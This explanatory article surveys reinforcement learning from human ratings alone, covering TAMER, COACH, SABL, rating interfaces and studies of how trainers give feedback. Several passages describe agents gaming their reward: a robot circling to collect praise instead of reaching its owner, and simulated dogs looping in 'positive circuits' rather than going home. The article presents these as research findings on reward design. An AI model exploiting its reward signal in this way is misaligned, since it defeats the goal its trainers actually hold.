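# Learning from human reward alone: training agents to maximise the numbers people give them

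## What it means to use human ratings as the only reward

In learning from human reward, a person watches what a computer program does and rates it with numbers, and the program adjusts its behaviour to earn the highest numbers it can. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning by trial and error. Most reinforcement learning takes its numbers from a programmed rule, such as the score of a game, but in this method they come only from the person.

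Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, reported an early experiment of this kind, in which nine people each taught a program to play Tetris. While each piece fell, the trainer could rate where the program had put the previous one. The instructions, which Knox and Stone (2009) put online in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, told trainers to press p for a positive rating and n for a negative one, and to press several times for a stronger rating. The trainers knew that the program was supposed to clear many lines, and the AI students among them were promised a prize for the best trainer. The program never received the line count and learned only from the ratings. By the third game, these programs were clearing about 66 lines on average.

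### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which it makes the next. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In Tetris, the state is the pattern of filled cells plus the piece now falling. A board 10 cells wide and 20 high allows more than 2²⁰⁰ states, so an agent has to generalise from the few it has met. An action is one of the choices open to the agent in a state. In Knox and Stone's work, a subroutine listed the legal resting places for the piece, and the agent's action was to pick one, rather than to move the piece left and right as a human player does. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

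After an action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In ordinary Tetris learning this is an environment reward: a programmed rule gives one point for each line cleared. The latest reward alone is a poor guide, since a placement that clears nothing now may set up three lines soon afterwards. Most algorithms therefore aim at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

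return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose one placement clears one line now and none later, while another clears nothing now but three lines two moves later. With γ = 0.9, the first has a return of 1 and the second a return of 0.9² × 3 = 2.43, so the second is better. With γ = 0.5, the second has a return of only 0.75, so the first is better. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic.

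Tetris pieces arrive at random, so the agent can at best work with an average return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state.

The standard formal description of such a learning task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of six items (S, A, T, γ, D, R). S is the set of possible states and A the set of possible actions. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. D gives the probability of each starting state, and R is the reward function. Together, these six items determine which policies are optimal.

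### A decision problem with the reward taken out

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the notation MDP\R for a Markov decision process without its reward function. An MDP\R describes everything that can happen but gives no standard for preferring one outcome to another, so no policy is optimal in it. That standard has to come from outside the MDP\R.

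In work on learning from human reward, people's ratings serve as the reward. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) described an agent that receives a sequence of states and opportunities to act, and occasionally a positive or negative number from a person who is watching and understands some measure of performance. The agent must use this information to find the policy that does best on that measure, without ever being given the measure itself. Knox and Stone had described the trainer's authority more bluntly in a paper the year before: "Behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct."

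An agent that learns from "human reward alone" gets all its reward from people, but it can start with other human knowledge built in. The Tetris agent's designers described each board by 22 numbers, such as the column heights and the count of holes, taken from earlier Tetris research. The agent could also compute what the board would look like after each possible placement, with any completed lines removed. But it had no basis for ranking a cleared line above a heap of gaps until a trainer began rating its play by pressing keys.

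### The learning objective and the task objective

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) distinguishes the task objective from the learning objective. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, and it is the standard by which people finally judge the result. The learning objective is the quantity that the agent's algorithm computes from ratings and maximises, and it is the only one of the two that exists inside the agent. In the Tetris experiment, the task objective was the number of lines cleared, and the learning objective was the rating that the agent predicted for the current placement.

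The designer picks the learning objective and has real latitude in doing so. From the same key presses one agent might pursue the highest rating for its next move, and another the highest total over the coming hour. The trainer sets the task objective, and may change it halfway through a session without telling anyone. (In experiments the researchers usually assign the task, so that they can measure the outcome.)

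Knox and Stone give the example of a robot whose owner wants it to come to her. She gives a positive rating for every movement that brings it closer and no rating for anything else. If the robot tries to maximise the sum of its future ratings, in some settings it can collect more by going round in circles than by reaching her. This happens because of how the algorithm adds up the ratings, even though the objective seems sensible and the owner has made no mistake in any single rating.

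An agent can therefore do very well on the learning objective and badly on the task. Knox and Stone call a policy "MDP optimal" if it earns the highest return and "task optimal" if it does best at what the trainer wants, and their article contains many cases of policies that are MDP optimal but not task optimal. The distinction matters when deciding how to fix a badly behaved agent. If the agent has not yet learned how to earn high ratings, more training should help. If it has learned how, and the behaviour that earns the most is the wrong behaviour, more training will only entrench the fault. The designer then has to change the learning objective, or the trainer has to change the ratings.

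### What the method gains and what it costs

Given this risk, it would be odd to discard a good environment reward, but often none exists. Abbeel and Ng gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each, and although both men could drive, neither believed he could write those weights down. Stating the goal in English does not help much either. They suggested "personal happiness" as the true reward for driving, but an algorithm needs a number for each state. They reported that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes the same difficulty in specifying rewards for AI systems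 in increasingly complex tasks.

Ratings also let people who cannot program train agents. A trainer has to see what the agent does, judge it and press a key, which requires less of her than performing the task would. Four of the nine Tetris trainers had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone did not compare them with the others, and the sample is far too small for that, but it does show that laypeople can use the interface. *Deep TAMER* (2017) provides better evidence that being able to judge the task is enough. Nine people first played an Atari bowling game themselves and then each trained an agent to play it for 15 minutes. Every agent ended up matching or beating its trainer's average score.

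When human ratings are the only reward, the trainer decides what counts as good behaviour. *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) lists users' ability to designate "correct" behaviour for themselves as one of two main benefits. If two owners want different things from the same robot, no single programmed reward would serve both.

Human ratings can also speed up learning. A person who understands the task can mark a bad placement immediately, long before the stack reaches the top of the board and ends the game, so the agent may need far fewer trials. This matters most when trials cause damage, such as wearing out a robot's joints or crashing a car into barriers. The 2009 paper also expressed the hope that human reward would let agents learn tasks too complex to learn unaided, but it did not test this.

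The drawback is that the agent has no other evidence of success. Knox and Stone describe it as having to maximise a performance "which it cannot measure". If a trainer misjudges a placement, the agent can't use the lines it clears to correct her mistake. If she leaves, learning ends. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving ratings by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not get the agent to play any better, and from the sixth game on most agents played with a fixed policy. Programs that learn from the line count keep improving for hundreds or thousands of games and end up playing much better, although Knox and Stone suspected that their method of updating the agent, rather than the ratings, limited its performance.

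Using human ratings as the only reward can also make results hard for researchers to check. Knox and Stone judged whether their Tetris agents had learned by counting cleared lines, a number they had withheld from the agents. They considered it "impractical to impossible" to measure performance directly against the trainer's own standard. Counting lines works for Tetris because its reward is easy to write down. The best argument for human ratings is that they can train agents on tasks whose reward nobody can write down, but those tasks have no such count.

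### Neighbouring methods

Many well-known systems add ratings to an environment reward instead of replacing it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates additive shaping from reward replacement. The Tetris agent is a case of replacement under that division. The word "shaping" has caused some confusion. Knox and Stone took it from animal training, where it means rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants. In reinforcement learning it more often means adding a reward to the environment's. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, accordingly list TAMER under "reward shaping", while noting that human reward may replace the environment's completely. They also describe a mixture, DQN-TAMER, which trains one agent on ratings and another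 on environment reward, then acts on a weighted average of the two policies. The environment reward in such a system can make up for poor ratings, so its successes are weaker evidence of what ratings can do.

A person can also make up for the missing reward function in an MDP\R by demonstrating the task. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm takes recordings of an expert, looks for a reward function on which the expert outscores every policy it has found so far, trains a new policy on that function, and repeats. A rating only evaluates the action the agent took, while a demonstration shows it a good one. However, people can rate tasks they could never perform themselves, such as flying a helicopter.

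Human feedback for language models usually takes the form of comparisons. An annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model, a learned function that scores answers, is trained to score the preferred answers higher. Comparing two bad answers leaves no record that both were bad, whereas two low ratings would. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also points out that a person must assess twice as many stretches of behaviour to give the same number of judgements. However, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) analysed how closely different kinds of feedback constrain a reward function, and found that comparisons impose the strongest constraints overall, while demonstrations give more per query on a tight budget.

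### From chat rooms to language models

In May 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (*Cobot*) let the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, reward and punish a software agent with typed commands. Those users were its only source of reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, 2006) combined human ratings with a programmed reward. They asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot to bake a cake in a simulated kitchen called Sophie's Kitchen. The players sent ratings between −1 and 1 with the mouse, and the program added a −1 for disasters such as eggs in the oven. TAMER, in 2008 and 2009, used ratings alone and gave the agent a model that predicts them. Deep TAMER also used ratings alone, but built that model from a deep neural network. With language models, feedback again came from scattered users, as it had in LambdaMOO, but from far more of them.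 Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a model at Meta on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people leave on a chatbot's messages, together with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In the same year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to the training of GPT-4o as one reward signal among several.

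## What people mean by the numbers they give, and how to collect them

When a trainer presses a key for "+1", the agent receives only a number, so its designer has to decide in advance what that number means. Researchers have built agents using four different interpretations, and the same key presses can teach one of those agents the task while teaching another never to finish it.

### Four readings of a "+1"

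*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses a small task in which the readings differ. A virtual dog walks on a three-by-three grid of tiles. It starts at the bottom left, its house is at the top right, and a garden covers the four tiles at the bottom right. The trainer wants the dog to go up twice and then right twice. Suppose the dog takes its first step up and the trainer gives +1.

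A designer can treat the rating as a reward to add up, in which case the dog should earn +1 as often as it can. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each correct step and nothing for a step back. With γ = 0.9, walking straight home earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, and then the episode ends. Stepping back and forth between the first two tiles forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26, so a dog that maximises its return never goes home. A loop like this, which gives a positive total reward each time round, is called a positive circuit.

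A designer can also treat the rating as a label on the last action, as in TAMER. The agent learns that "up" from the starting tile is worth +1, and on each tile it picks the action with the highest predicted rating. Because it is myopic, it has no reason to go back and collect the same +1 again, and with this trainer the dog reaches home.

Another reading is that the rating compares an action with the agent's recent behaviour, so +1 means "better than what you have been doing". Suppose the trainer privately values three actions at 1, 2 and 3. The middle action earns about +1 when the dog nearly always takes the worst one, but about −1 once the dog has learned to take the best. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, formalised this idea with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's current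 average, and built an algorithm called COACH on it. On this reading, a dog that always goes up should get ratings near zero for doing so, which doesn't mean the trainer is displeased.

Finally, a rating can be evidence about the behaviour the trainer has in mind. The agent gives each possible target policy π\* a probability and updates it after every rating f for an action a in a state s:

P(π\* | history) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) × …

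Ho and colleagues' grid allows 2,592 policies, and half of them go up from the starting tile. If a trainer is nine times as likely to give +1 after a right step as after a wrong one, the first +1 for going up moves the odds that "up" is right from 1:1 to 9:1, and a second moves them to 81:1. Further praise for this step adds little information. The starting probabilities P(π\*) determine what the +1 implies about other tiles. If all 2,592 policies are equally likely, it implies nothing. Ho and colleagues also tried a narrower set of 398 policies, each the best for some way of marking the tiles as good, bad or neutral. Within that set, praise for one step can change the odds for steps elsewhere.

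The choice affects how fast agents learn as well as what they learn. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites experiments in which agents learned more efficiently when they treated good/bad ratings as information about the right policy rather than as reward, but it also notes that the designer has to judge what suits each application.

### The same step after different behaviour

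MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether a rating depends on what the agent did earlier. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They told each person that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the trainer set a slider that ran from −50 to 50. It had marked points for punishments such as scolding and a mild electric shock, for rewards such as praise and treats, and for "Do Nothing" at zero.

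The dog learned nothing from this because the researchers had scripted all three of its walks. In the first two, each dog behaved as described, and in the third, every dog took the alright route. So on the first step of the third walk, people rated the same move from the same tile, and only the dog's history differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
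| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

One group rated the step positively, while the others rated it negatively. A fixed label on the action cannot explain this difference. The evidence reading cannot explain it either if the agent assumes that trainers judge each step only against the target.

The relative reading fits the results only partly. If people had rated pure improvement, the alright dog, which was repeating itself, should have scored about zero, and the good dog, which had got worse, should have scored lowest. Instead, the alright dog had the lowest mean, though the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant, and only the bad dog's scores clearly differed from the rest. The ratings fit a simpler account about as well, in which people mark a detour as wrong but make an exception when it follows something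 much worse. MacGlashan and colleagues had also told everyone beforehand how good the dog was, which encourages a comparison that a trainer meeting a new agent might not make.

### Praise as a message

The idea that trainers intend the agent to add up their rewards does much worse. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 39 people rated every possible step on the three-by-three grid, each taken by a different dog. A loop counted as a positive circuit only if both its steps earned more than zero or the trainer had separately said that a dog would welcome that mixture of rewards and punishments. By this standard, 36 of the 39 created at least one. The long loop through the garden and back to the start earned +1.20 on average, where a single step could earn at most 1.

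Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people, because a shock or a biscuit may seem like an incentive and praise like a message. Half could give only physical treatment (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and half only spoken comments. The results showed no detectable difference, as 36 of the 40 people in the first group created positive circuits and 35 of the 40 in the second did.

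In later experiments, three groups of 180 people each trained a learner that responded to their ratings, so they could watch the consequences. Two groups saw the learner as a dog and one as a preschool child. Some learners maximised total reward, and others inferred a target policy. Over ten "game days", people taught both kinds to keep to the path. They usually got the inferring learners into the house, but they struggled with the maximisers, which stayed outside collecting praise. Simulated trainers taught every kind of learner by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing walking backwards or into the garden. The human trainers in the first group did not reduce their praise for intermediate steps any more when the learner was exploiting it than when the learner was learning well.

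These results are strong evidence against adding ratings up over a long horizon. They don't distinguish the label reading from the evidence reading, because none of the learners was myopic. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house, which neither reading predicts. A myopic agent trained by those 16 would learn to stay on the path but little about which way to walk.

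### Ratings about what comes next

In all four readings, a rating refers to something the agent has already done. But the people who taught the simulated robot Sophie to bake a cake often used ratings to tell her what to do next. They could rate an object by clicking on it, and the instructions described these ratings as feedback messages. Yet for 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object ratings concerned the object Sophie had last used. Thomaz and colleagues also looked at moments when Sophie faced the shelf and the bowl or baking tray was on it, still empty. An empty bowl or tray on the shelf gave players nothing to reward, so a positive rating for it could only be a hint to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such ratings.

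The learning algorithm ignored which object a player had clicked, so such a hint could reinforce whatever Sophie had just done. Many players noticed that object ratings had no special effect and stopped using them. Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the agent to accept guidance, and in a second user study Thomaz and colleagues reported significant improvements on several measures of learning. In later work they gave people a separate button for encouragement, and people then used ratings less often to encourage the agent. Designers who want ratings to have a single meaning may need to give people separate ways to offer guidance and encouragement.

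### What a trainer's silence can mean

Trainers leave many actions unrated. An agent that adds up rewards counts silence as zero, and COACH leaves its policy unchanged when the trainer is silent. Robert Loftin and colleagues (2014) instead treated silence as evidence in an algorithm called strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), which builds on differences in trainers' habits. Some trainers mostly reward good steps and don't respond to bad ones, while others respond only when something goes wrong.

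SABL describes a trainer with one number for how often she makes mistakes and two for how often she stays silent. The chance that she stays silent when she could have given a reward is μ⁺, and the chance that she stays silent when she could have given a punishment is μ⁻. If we ignore mistakes, silence follows a right step with probability μ⁺ and a wrong step with probability μ⁻, so each silence multiplies the odds that the step was right by μ⁺/μ⁻. If a trainer rewards only 20% of right steps but punishes 90% of wrong ones, her silence multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, which makes it strong approval. If a trainer has the opposite habits, her silence divides the odds by 8. If she stays silent equally often after right and wrong steps, the agent learns nothing from her silence.

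The agent can also estimate these habits during the session by checking how the trainer responds to steps whose correctness it has already worked out. But the model depends on the trainer paying attention. If she leaves the room, an agent that has learned to treat her silence as approval will grow more confident that whatever it is doing is right.

### Keys, sliders and instructions

The simplest interface has one key for good and one for bad. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) gives the usual argument that an ordinary observer can tell good from bad, while a fine-grained score requires the trainer to understand the task well and judge behaviour quantitatively and objectively. *FRESH* (2020) adds two buttons, "not sure" and "skip", for a trainer who cannot decide or thinks she has rated enough of an episode. The agent learns from neither, but they save the trainer a lot of time.

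People can still convey strength with two keys by pressing them repeatedly, as the Tetris trainers did. COACH also adds up presses that come in quick succession. The software then has to separate one judgement from the next. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, far faster than a person can react, so three presses could be one emphatic rating or three separate ones. Sophie's Kitchen kept only the latest rating in each cycle of the program, so three hurried ratings within a cycle counted as one.

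People do not use all of a slider, so it avoids this problem less than it seems to. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 79% of answers lay very close to one of the five marked points. A continuous slider with five labels therefore works mostly as a five-point scale, and Ho and colleagues used five buttons in their later experiments.

Instructions matter at least as much as the controls. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018) describes an attempt to learn from eBay shoppers, who saw five stars and the words "rate this translation" beside machine-translated product titles. The company collected about 148,000 ratings, but learning from them failed. Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the same titles with proper instructions, and their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). The experts tended to agree with the shoppers'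 high ratings and disagree with the low ones, some of which may have been complaints about something other than the translation.

Even attentive people with a clear goal score different things. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people rate a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game of finding three cards that fit together under certain rules. The researchers did not tell them how to score a wrong answer. Nine people gave partial credit only for cards that belonged to the correct answer, seven gave it only for how close the three chosen cards came to obeying the rules, and 20 gave it for both.

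Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each person's scores, used it to score millions of new boards, and trained a separate neural network on each person's formula. Some networks found the right cards on every test board, while the worst found them on 3.2% of boards, compared with about 1.8% for guessing. Since a formula gives the same board the same score every time, inconsistent scoring cannot explain the difference between networks. The researchers found no significant link between a network's success and how much its trainer knew about machine learning or the game.

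### Whether finer scales help

A graded scale lets a trainer distinguish a passable step from an excellent one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls graded ratings significantly more expressive than comparisons, but warns that people calibrate them poorly, disagree more with one another and are swayed by the order of the examples.

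*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compared a graded scale with two buttons. Ninety online workers watched short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half judged each move good or bad, and the other half gave it a number from 0 to 10. Without warning, the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred. Workers with two buttons gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of clips. Workers with the scale repeated their exact number for only 25.2%, but came within one point for 58.2% and within two points for 77.7%.

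Answers spread evenly at random on an 11-point scale would fall within two points of each other only about 40% of the time, against 50% agreement with two buttons, so the two-point margin does not explain the result by itself. Grading on the scale also took hardly any longer than using two buttons, with both groups taking just under 30 minutes for the whole job.

Graded ratings shifted more than two-button ratings as the job went on. Between the first and second halves, 27 of the 45 graders changed their pattern of ratings significantly, compared with 15 of the 45 people with two buttons. Graders also differed more from one another.

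Yu and colleagues then trained a TAMER agent on each person's ratings, with no environment reward, and ran it on the real robot. They measured success with a programmed score that ranged from −50 to 14. Agents trained on raw grades scored about 0.9 points lower on average than agents trained on good/bad judgements. When they counted grades above five as good and the rest as bad, the result barely changed.

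The grades helped only after a filter called STEADY reinterpreted them. STEADY sorts one person's ratings into a good group and a bad group, placing each new rating in whichever group makes the two more distinct. It then gives more weight to ratings that are extreme for that person. Agents trained on the filtered grades scored 4.22 points higher than agents trained on good/bad judgements. The comparison somewhat favours grades, because the good/bad judgements were not filtered. It also covers only one easy task, with recorded ratings.

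Translation ratings also need to be adjusted for each person. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked 16 students to rate 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 others to choose the better of two. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Raters agreed with one another about equally on ratings (0.23) and comparisons (0.24). Rescaling each person's ratings by that person's own average and spread raised agreement on ratings to 0.28, which is still weak. The students found comparing slightly easier. They were also more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant.

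Even so, reward models trained on the rescaled ratings predicted translation quality better than models trained on comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues used the ratings of those 800 translations to supply the reward for further training of a translation system. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, improved by more than one point.

An interface can also help people rate consistently. The one in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows each new example next to four that the user has already scored, two with similar predicted scores and two with similar movements. The user can then revise the old scores. In a small test on a simulated button-pressing task, about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) combines grading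 with comparison by showing the user two examples and having them move a slider towards the better one. Agents learned significantly better from the slider than from plain choices, although users found it slightly harder to use and no more expressive.

### Ratings that thin out

Trainers often give fewer ratings as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that trainers may be tired, but think it more likely that they see no need to praise what the agent now does reliably. Ho and colleagues have better evidence, because their interface required a rating after every step and people could not stop giving them. Their virtual dog was scripted to improve for four days and then perform perfectly for a week. Ratings for its correct steps shrank steadily, but still averaged 0.43 out of a possible 1 after the perfect week. People seem to have been adjusting their judgement, although boredom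 might also have made them move the slider less far.

In Sophie's Kitchen, by contrast, the rate of ratings rose over the first three quarters of the session, to around one per action for many players. The average was 0.77 ratings per action. Thomaz and colleagues think that players rated more once they saw that their ratings worked. Unlike the dog, Sophie still had more to learn, and she improved in visible jumps when she restarted after a failure.

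Guangliang Li and colleagues (2013) tried to keep people involved by changing what they saw on screen. In a study with 51 people training TAMER agents, one display showed the agent's uncertainty and another showed its performance. Both led people to train for longer and give more ratings, but only the performance display led to better agents. Li and colleagues concluded that people try to improve whatever number they are shown, so a display can increase the quantity of ratings without improving the training.

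### Reactions people do not choose to give

People who have stopped pressing keys to give ratings may still react with their faces. DQN-TAMER, which mixes ratings with environment reward, used a camera to turn a user's facial expressions into ratings for an agent exploring a maze. In EMPATHIC, Yuchen Cui and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict reward from the faces of people watching an agent play a driving game. The network's predictions could then be used to improve the agent's policy in that game and to evaluate a robot arm's movements in a different task.

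Brain recordings can also provide implicit feedback. When a person sees a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can detect a characteristic change in voltage called an error-related potential. Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues (2015) trained a device to make reaching movements using this signal as the reward. Implicit signals take no effort from the trainer, but they are even harder to interpret than deliberate ones, because a frown may concern the agent's last action, its whole plan or something unrelated, such as an email that has just arrived.

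### Turning drifting ratings into comparisons

Researchers often simulate human error as random scatter around a true rating. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) does this, and acknowledges that it may underestimate the errors real people make, such as misplaced clicks. Drift in a trainer's standard is harder to deal with than scatter. If a trainer becomes stricter over ten minutes, her ratings don't reflect a single standard, so averaging more of them will not recover one.

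*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) addresses drift in live ratings. It reuses data from an earlier system, GUIDE, in which 50 people watched agents play bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, and rated them continuously from −1 to 1. Each person rated for five minutes in bowling and ten in each of the other games. GUIDE's agents also receive a sparse environment reward at the end of an episode. Pref-GUIDE keeps this reward, so both systems learn from a mixture of human and environment reward. When the person leaves, GUIDE continues training with a reward model that predicts the ratings they would have given.

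Ji and Chen found that one person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical stretches of play at different times. They think that people reward exploration early on and expect results later. MacGlashan and colleagues would expect a similar shift from a trainer who judges an agent relative to its recent behaviour, so their algorithm, COACH, would use the differences that Ji and Chen remove as inconsistency. The stretches may also have been less alike than they looked, because each contained only three images, and searching a room for the second time can look just like searching it for the first.

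Pref-GUIDE assumes that a person's standard holds steady for about five seconds, which is long enough for ten ratings. It compares every rating in that window with every other, which gives 45 pairs, and records the higher-rated behaviour in each as the preferred one. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model r then learns to predict these preferences:

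P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the model scores A one point above B, it predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers A. A trainer who has become half a point stricter lowers all ten ratings in a window by the same amount, so the comparisons don't change. Like other comparisons, these lose the absolute level of the ratings, so five seconds of uniformly excellent play produces the same 45 ties as five seconds of uniformly aimless play.

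Ji and Chen also built a version that pools people's judgements. They trained one reward model per person, had all 50 models vote on each pair, and used the balance of votes as the label for a new reward model. A narrow majority therefore produces a weaker preference than a unanimous vote.

After the live phase, the agents trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. With ratings from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the one-person version of Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 people, it fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Short windows correct for shifts in a trainer's standards, but they can't help much if her ratings were poor from the start. The voting version did best with either group, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it even beat agents trained on a detailed reward that experts had written.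 In those two games, voting also beat the simpler method of training a single model on everyone's pooled data. Ji and Chen suggest that pooling was less effective there because people gave conflicting labels to similar behaviour.

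## Learning a model of the trainer's ratings

A trainer can rate only what she sees the agent do, but the agent also has to act in situations she has never seen, such as a new Tetris board. It has to predict from her past ratings how she would rate each possible placement of the piece.

Cobot's and Sophie's designers fed the ratings into standard reinforcement learning algorithms as reward, without a separate model to predict them. Knox and Stone gave their agent an explicit reward model and called the method TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. They write H(s, a) for the rating that the trainer would give to action a in state s, and Ĥ(s, a) for the agent's prediction of that rating. Learning Ĥ is a supervised learning problem in which each rated action is an example and its rating is the label.

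At every time step, a TAMER agent checks for a new rating and works out which recent action or actions the rating refers to. It then corrects Ĥ to bring the prediction closer to the rating, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

### How one rating changes the next move

In Tetris, each piece takes more than a second to fall, so the agent can apply any rating to the placement of the previous piece.

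The model describes a placement by how it changes the board. It multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the results to get a predicted rating. Suppose that it tracked only two features, the number of holes and the height of the tallest column, and that both weights started at zero. The agent places a piece that creates two holes and makes the tallest column one cell higher. The model predicts 0, but the trainer gives −1, so the error is −1. Each weight then moves by

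step size × error × change in the feature

With a step size of 0.1, the weight for holes becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2, and the weight for height becomes −0.1. The model now predicts a rating of −0.2 for any placement that adds one hole and no height, even on a completely different board. One key press from the trainer has therefore made the agent less likely to make holes on any board. She may not have minded the extra height, but the agent can learn that only from ratings of other placements.

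To choose its next move, the agent computes the board that each legal placement would produce, predicts a rating for each board, and chooses the placement with the highest prediction. It can do this in Tetris because the result of a placement is certain until the next piece appears. When an action can have several outcomes, Knox and Stone suggest averaging the features of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

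The predictions do not have to match the trainer's ratings in size. If the corrections are small and the training is short, Ĥ may never get close to the numbers she actually gives. What matters, as Knox and Stone point out, is that Ĥ puts the actions available in each state in the same order as H does:

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) if and only if H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

If the trainer would give +1 to one placement and −1 to another, predictions of 0.03 and 0.01 lead to the same choice as perfect ones.

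The correction is also a special case of a familiar reinforcement learning update, as Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, explain. Many algorithms adjust the estimated value of an action by an error of the form

reward + γ × (estimated value of what comes next) − (estimated value of the action)

If the reward is a human rating h and γ is zero, the error becomes TAMER's error, h − Ĥ(s, a). TAMER is therefore a myopic reinforcement learner as well as a supervised one. Knox and Stone left out future reward because they assumed that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when she rates it. On that assumption, her ratings already define a policy, and planning with them would add unnecessary computation.

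### Why the agent skips unrated actions

If no rating arrives, TAMER leaves the model unchanged. Knox and Stone say that a silent trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped training because she is satisfied with the agent.

Counting silence as a rating of zero would damage a well-trained agent in both cases. Suppose the model predicts +1 for a good action, and each silent step moves the prediction a tenth of the way to zero. After 22 unrated repetitions, the prediction would be below +0.1, lower than that of a mediocre action with a predicted rating of +0.2. An agent that skips these updates keeps its policy while the trainer is away. However, skipping them means that TAMER, unlike SABL, cannot learn from informative silences.

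Even an attentive trainer's ratings take effect after a short lag. By the time she has rated a Tetris placement, the agent has already chosen where the next piece will go, so it can repeat a bad move once before her first punishment takes effect.

### How always taking the best-looking action can still explore

Reinforcement learning agents usually take some actions at random, because an agent that always picks the action it estimates to be best may never discover a better one. Knox and Stone found that their agents did not need random actions in Tetris or in their second task, a car-driving problem.

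Suppose a state offers three actions, all with a predicted rating of 0. The agent picks one at random, and the trainer punishes that action. The action's predicted rating falls to −0.1, so the next time the agent is in that state, it tries one of the other two. If she punishes that one as well, the agent tries the third. In effect, the trainer directs exploration by making each bad action look worse than the ones the agent has not tried.

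This works less well when the first action is merely acceptable. If the trainer praises it, its predicted reward rises above zero and the agent keeps choosing it. The agent will try the alternatives only if the trainer starts to punish the acceptable action, which she has no reason to do unless she knows that a better one exists. Knox and Stone accept this limit and say that an agent needs some other way of choosing actions when the trainer does not know about some of them or cannot evaluate them.

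### Which action a rating refers to

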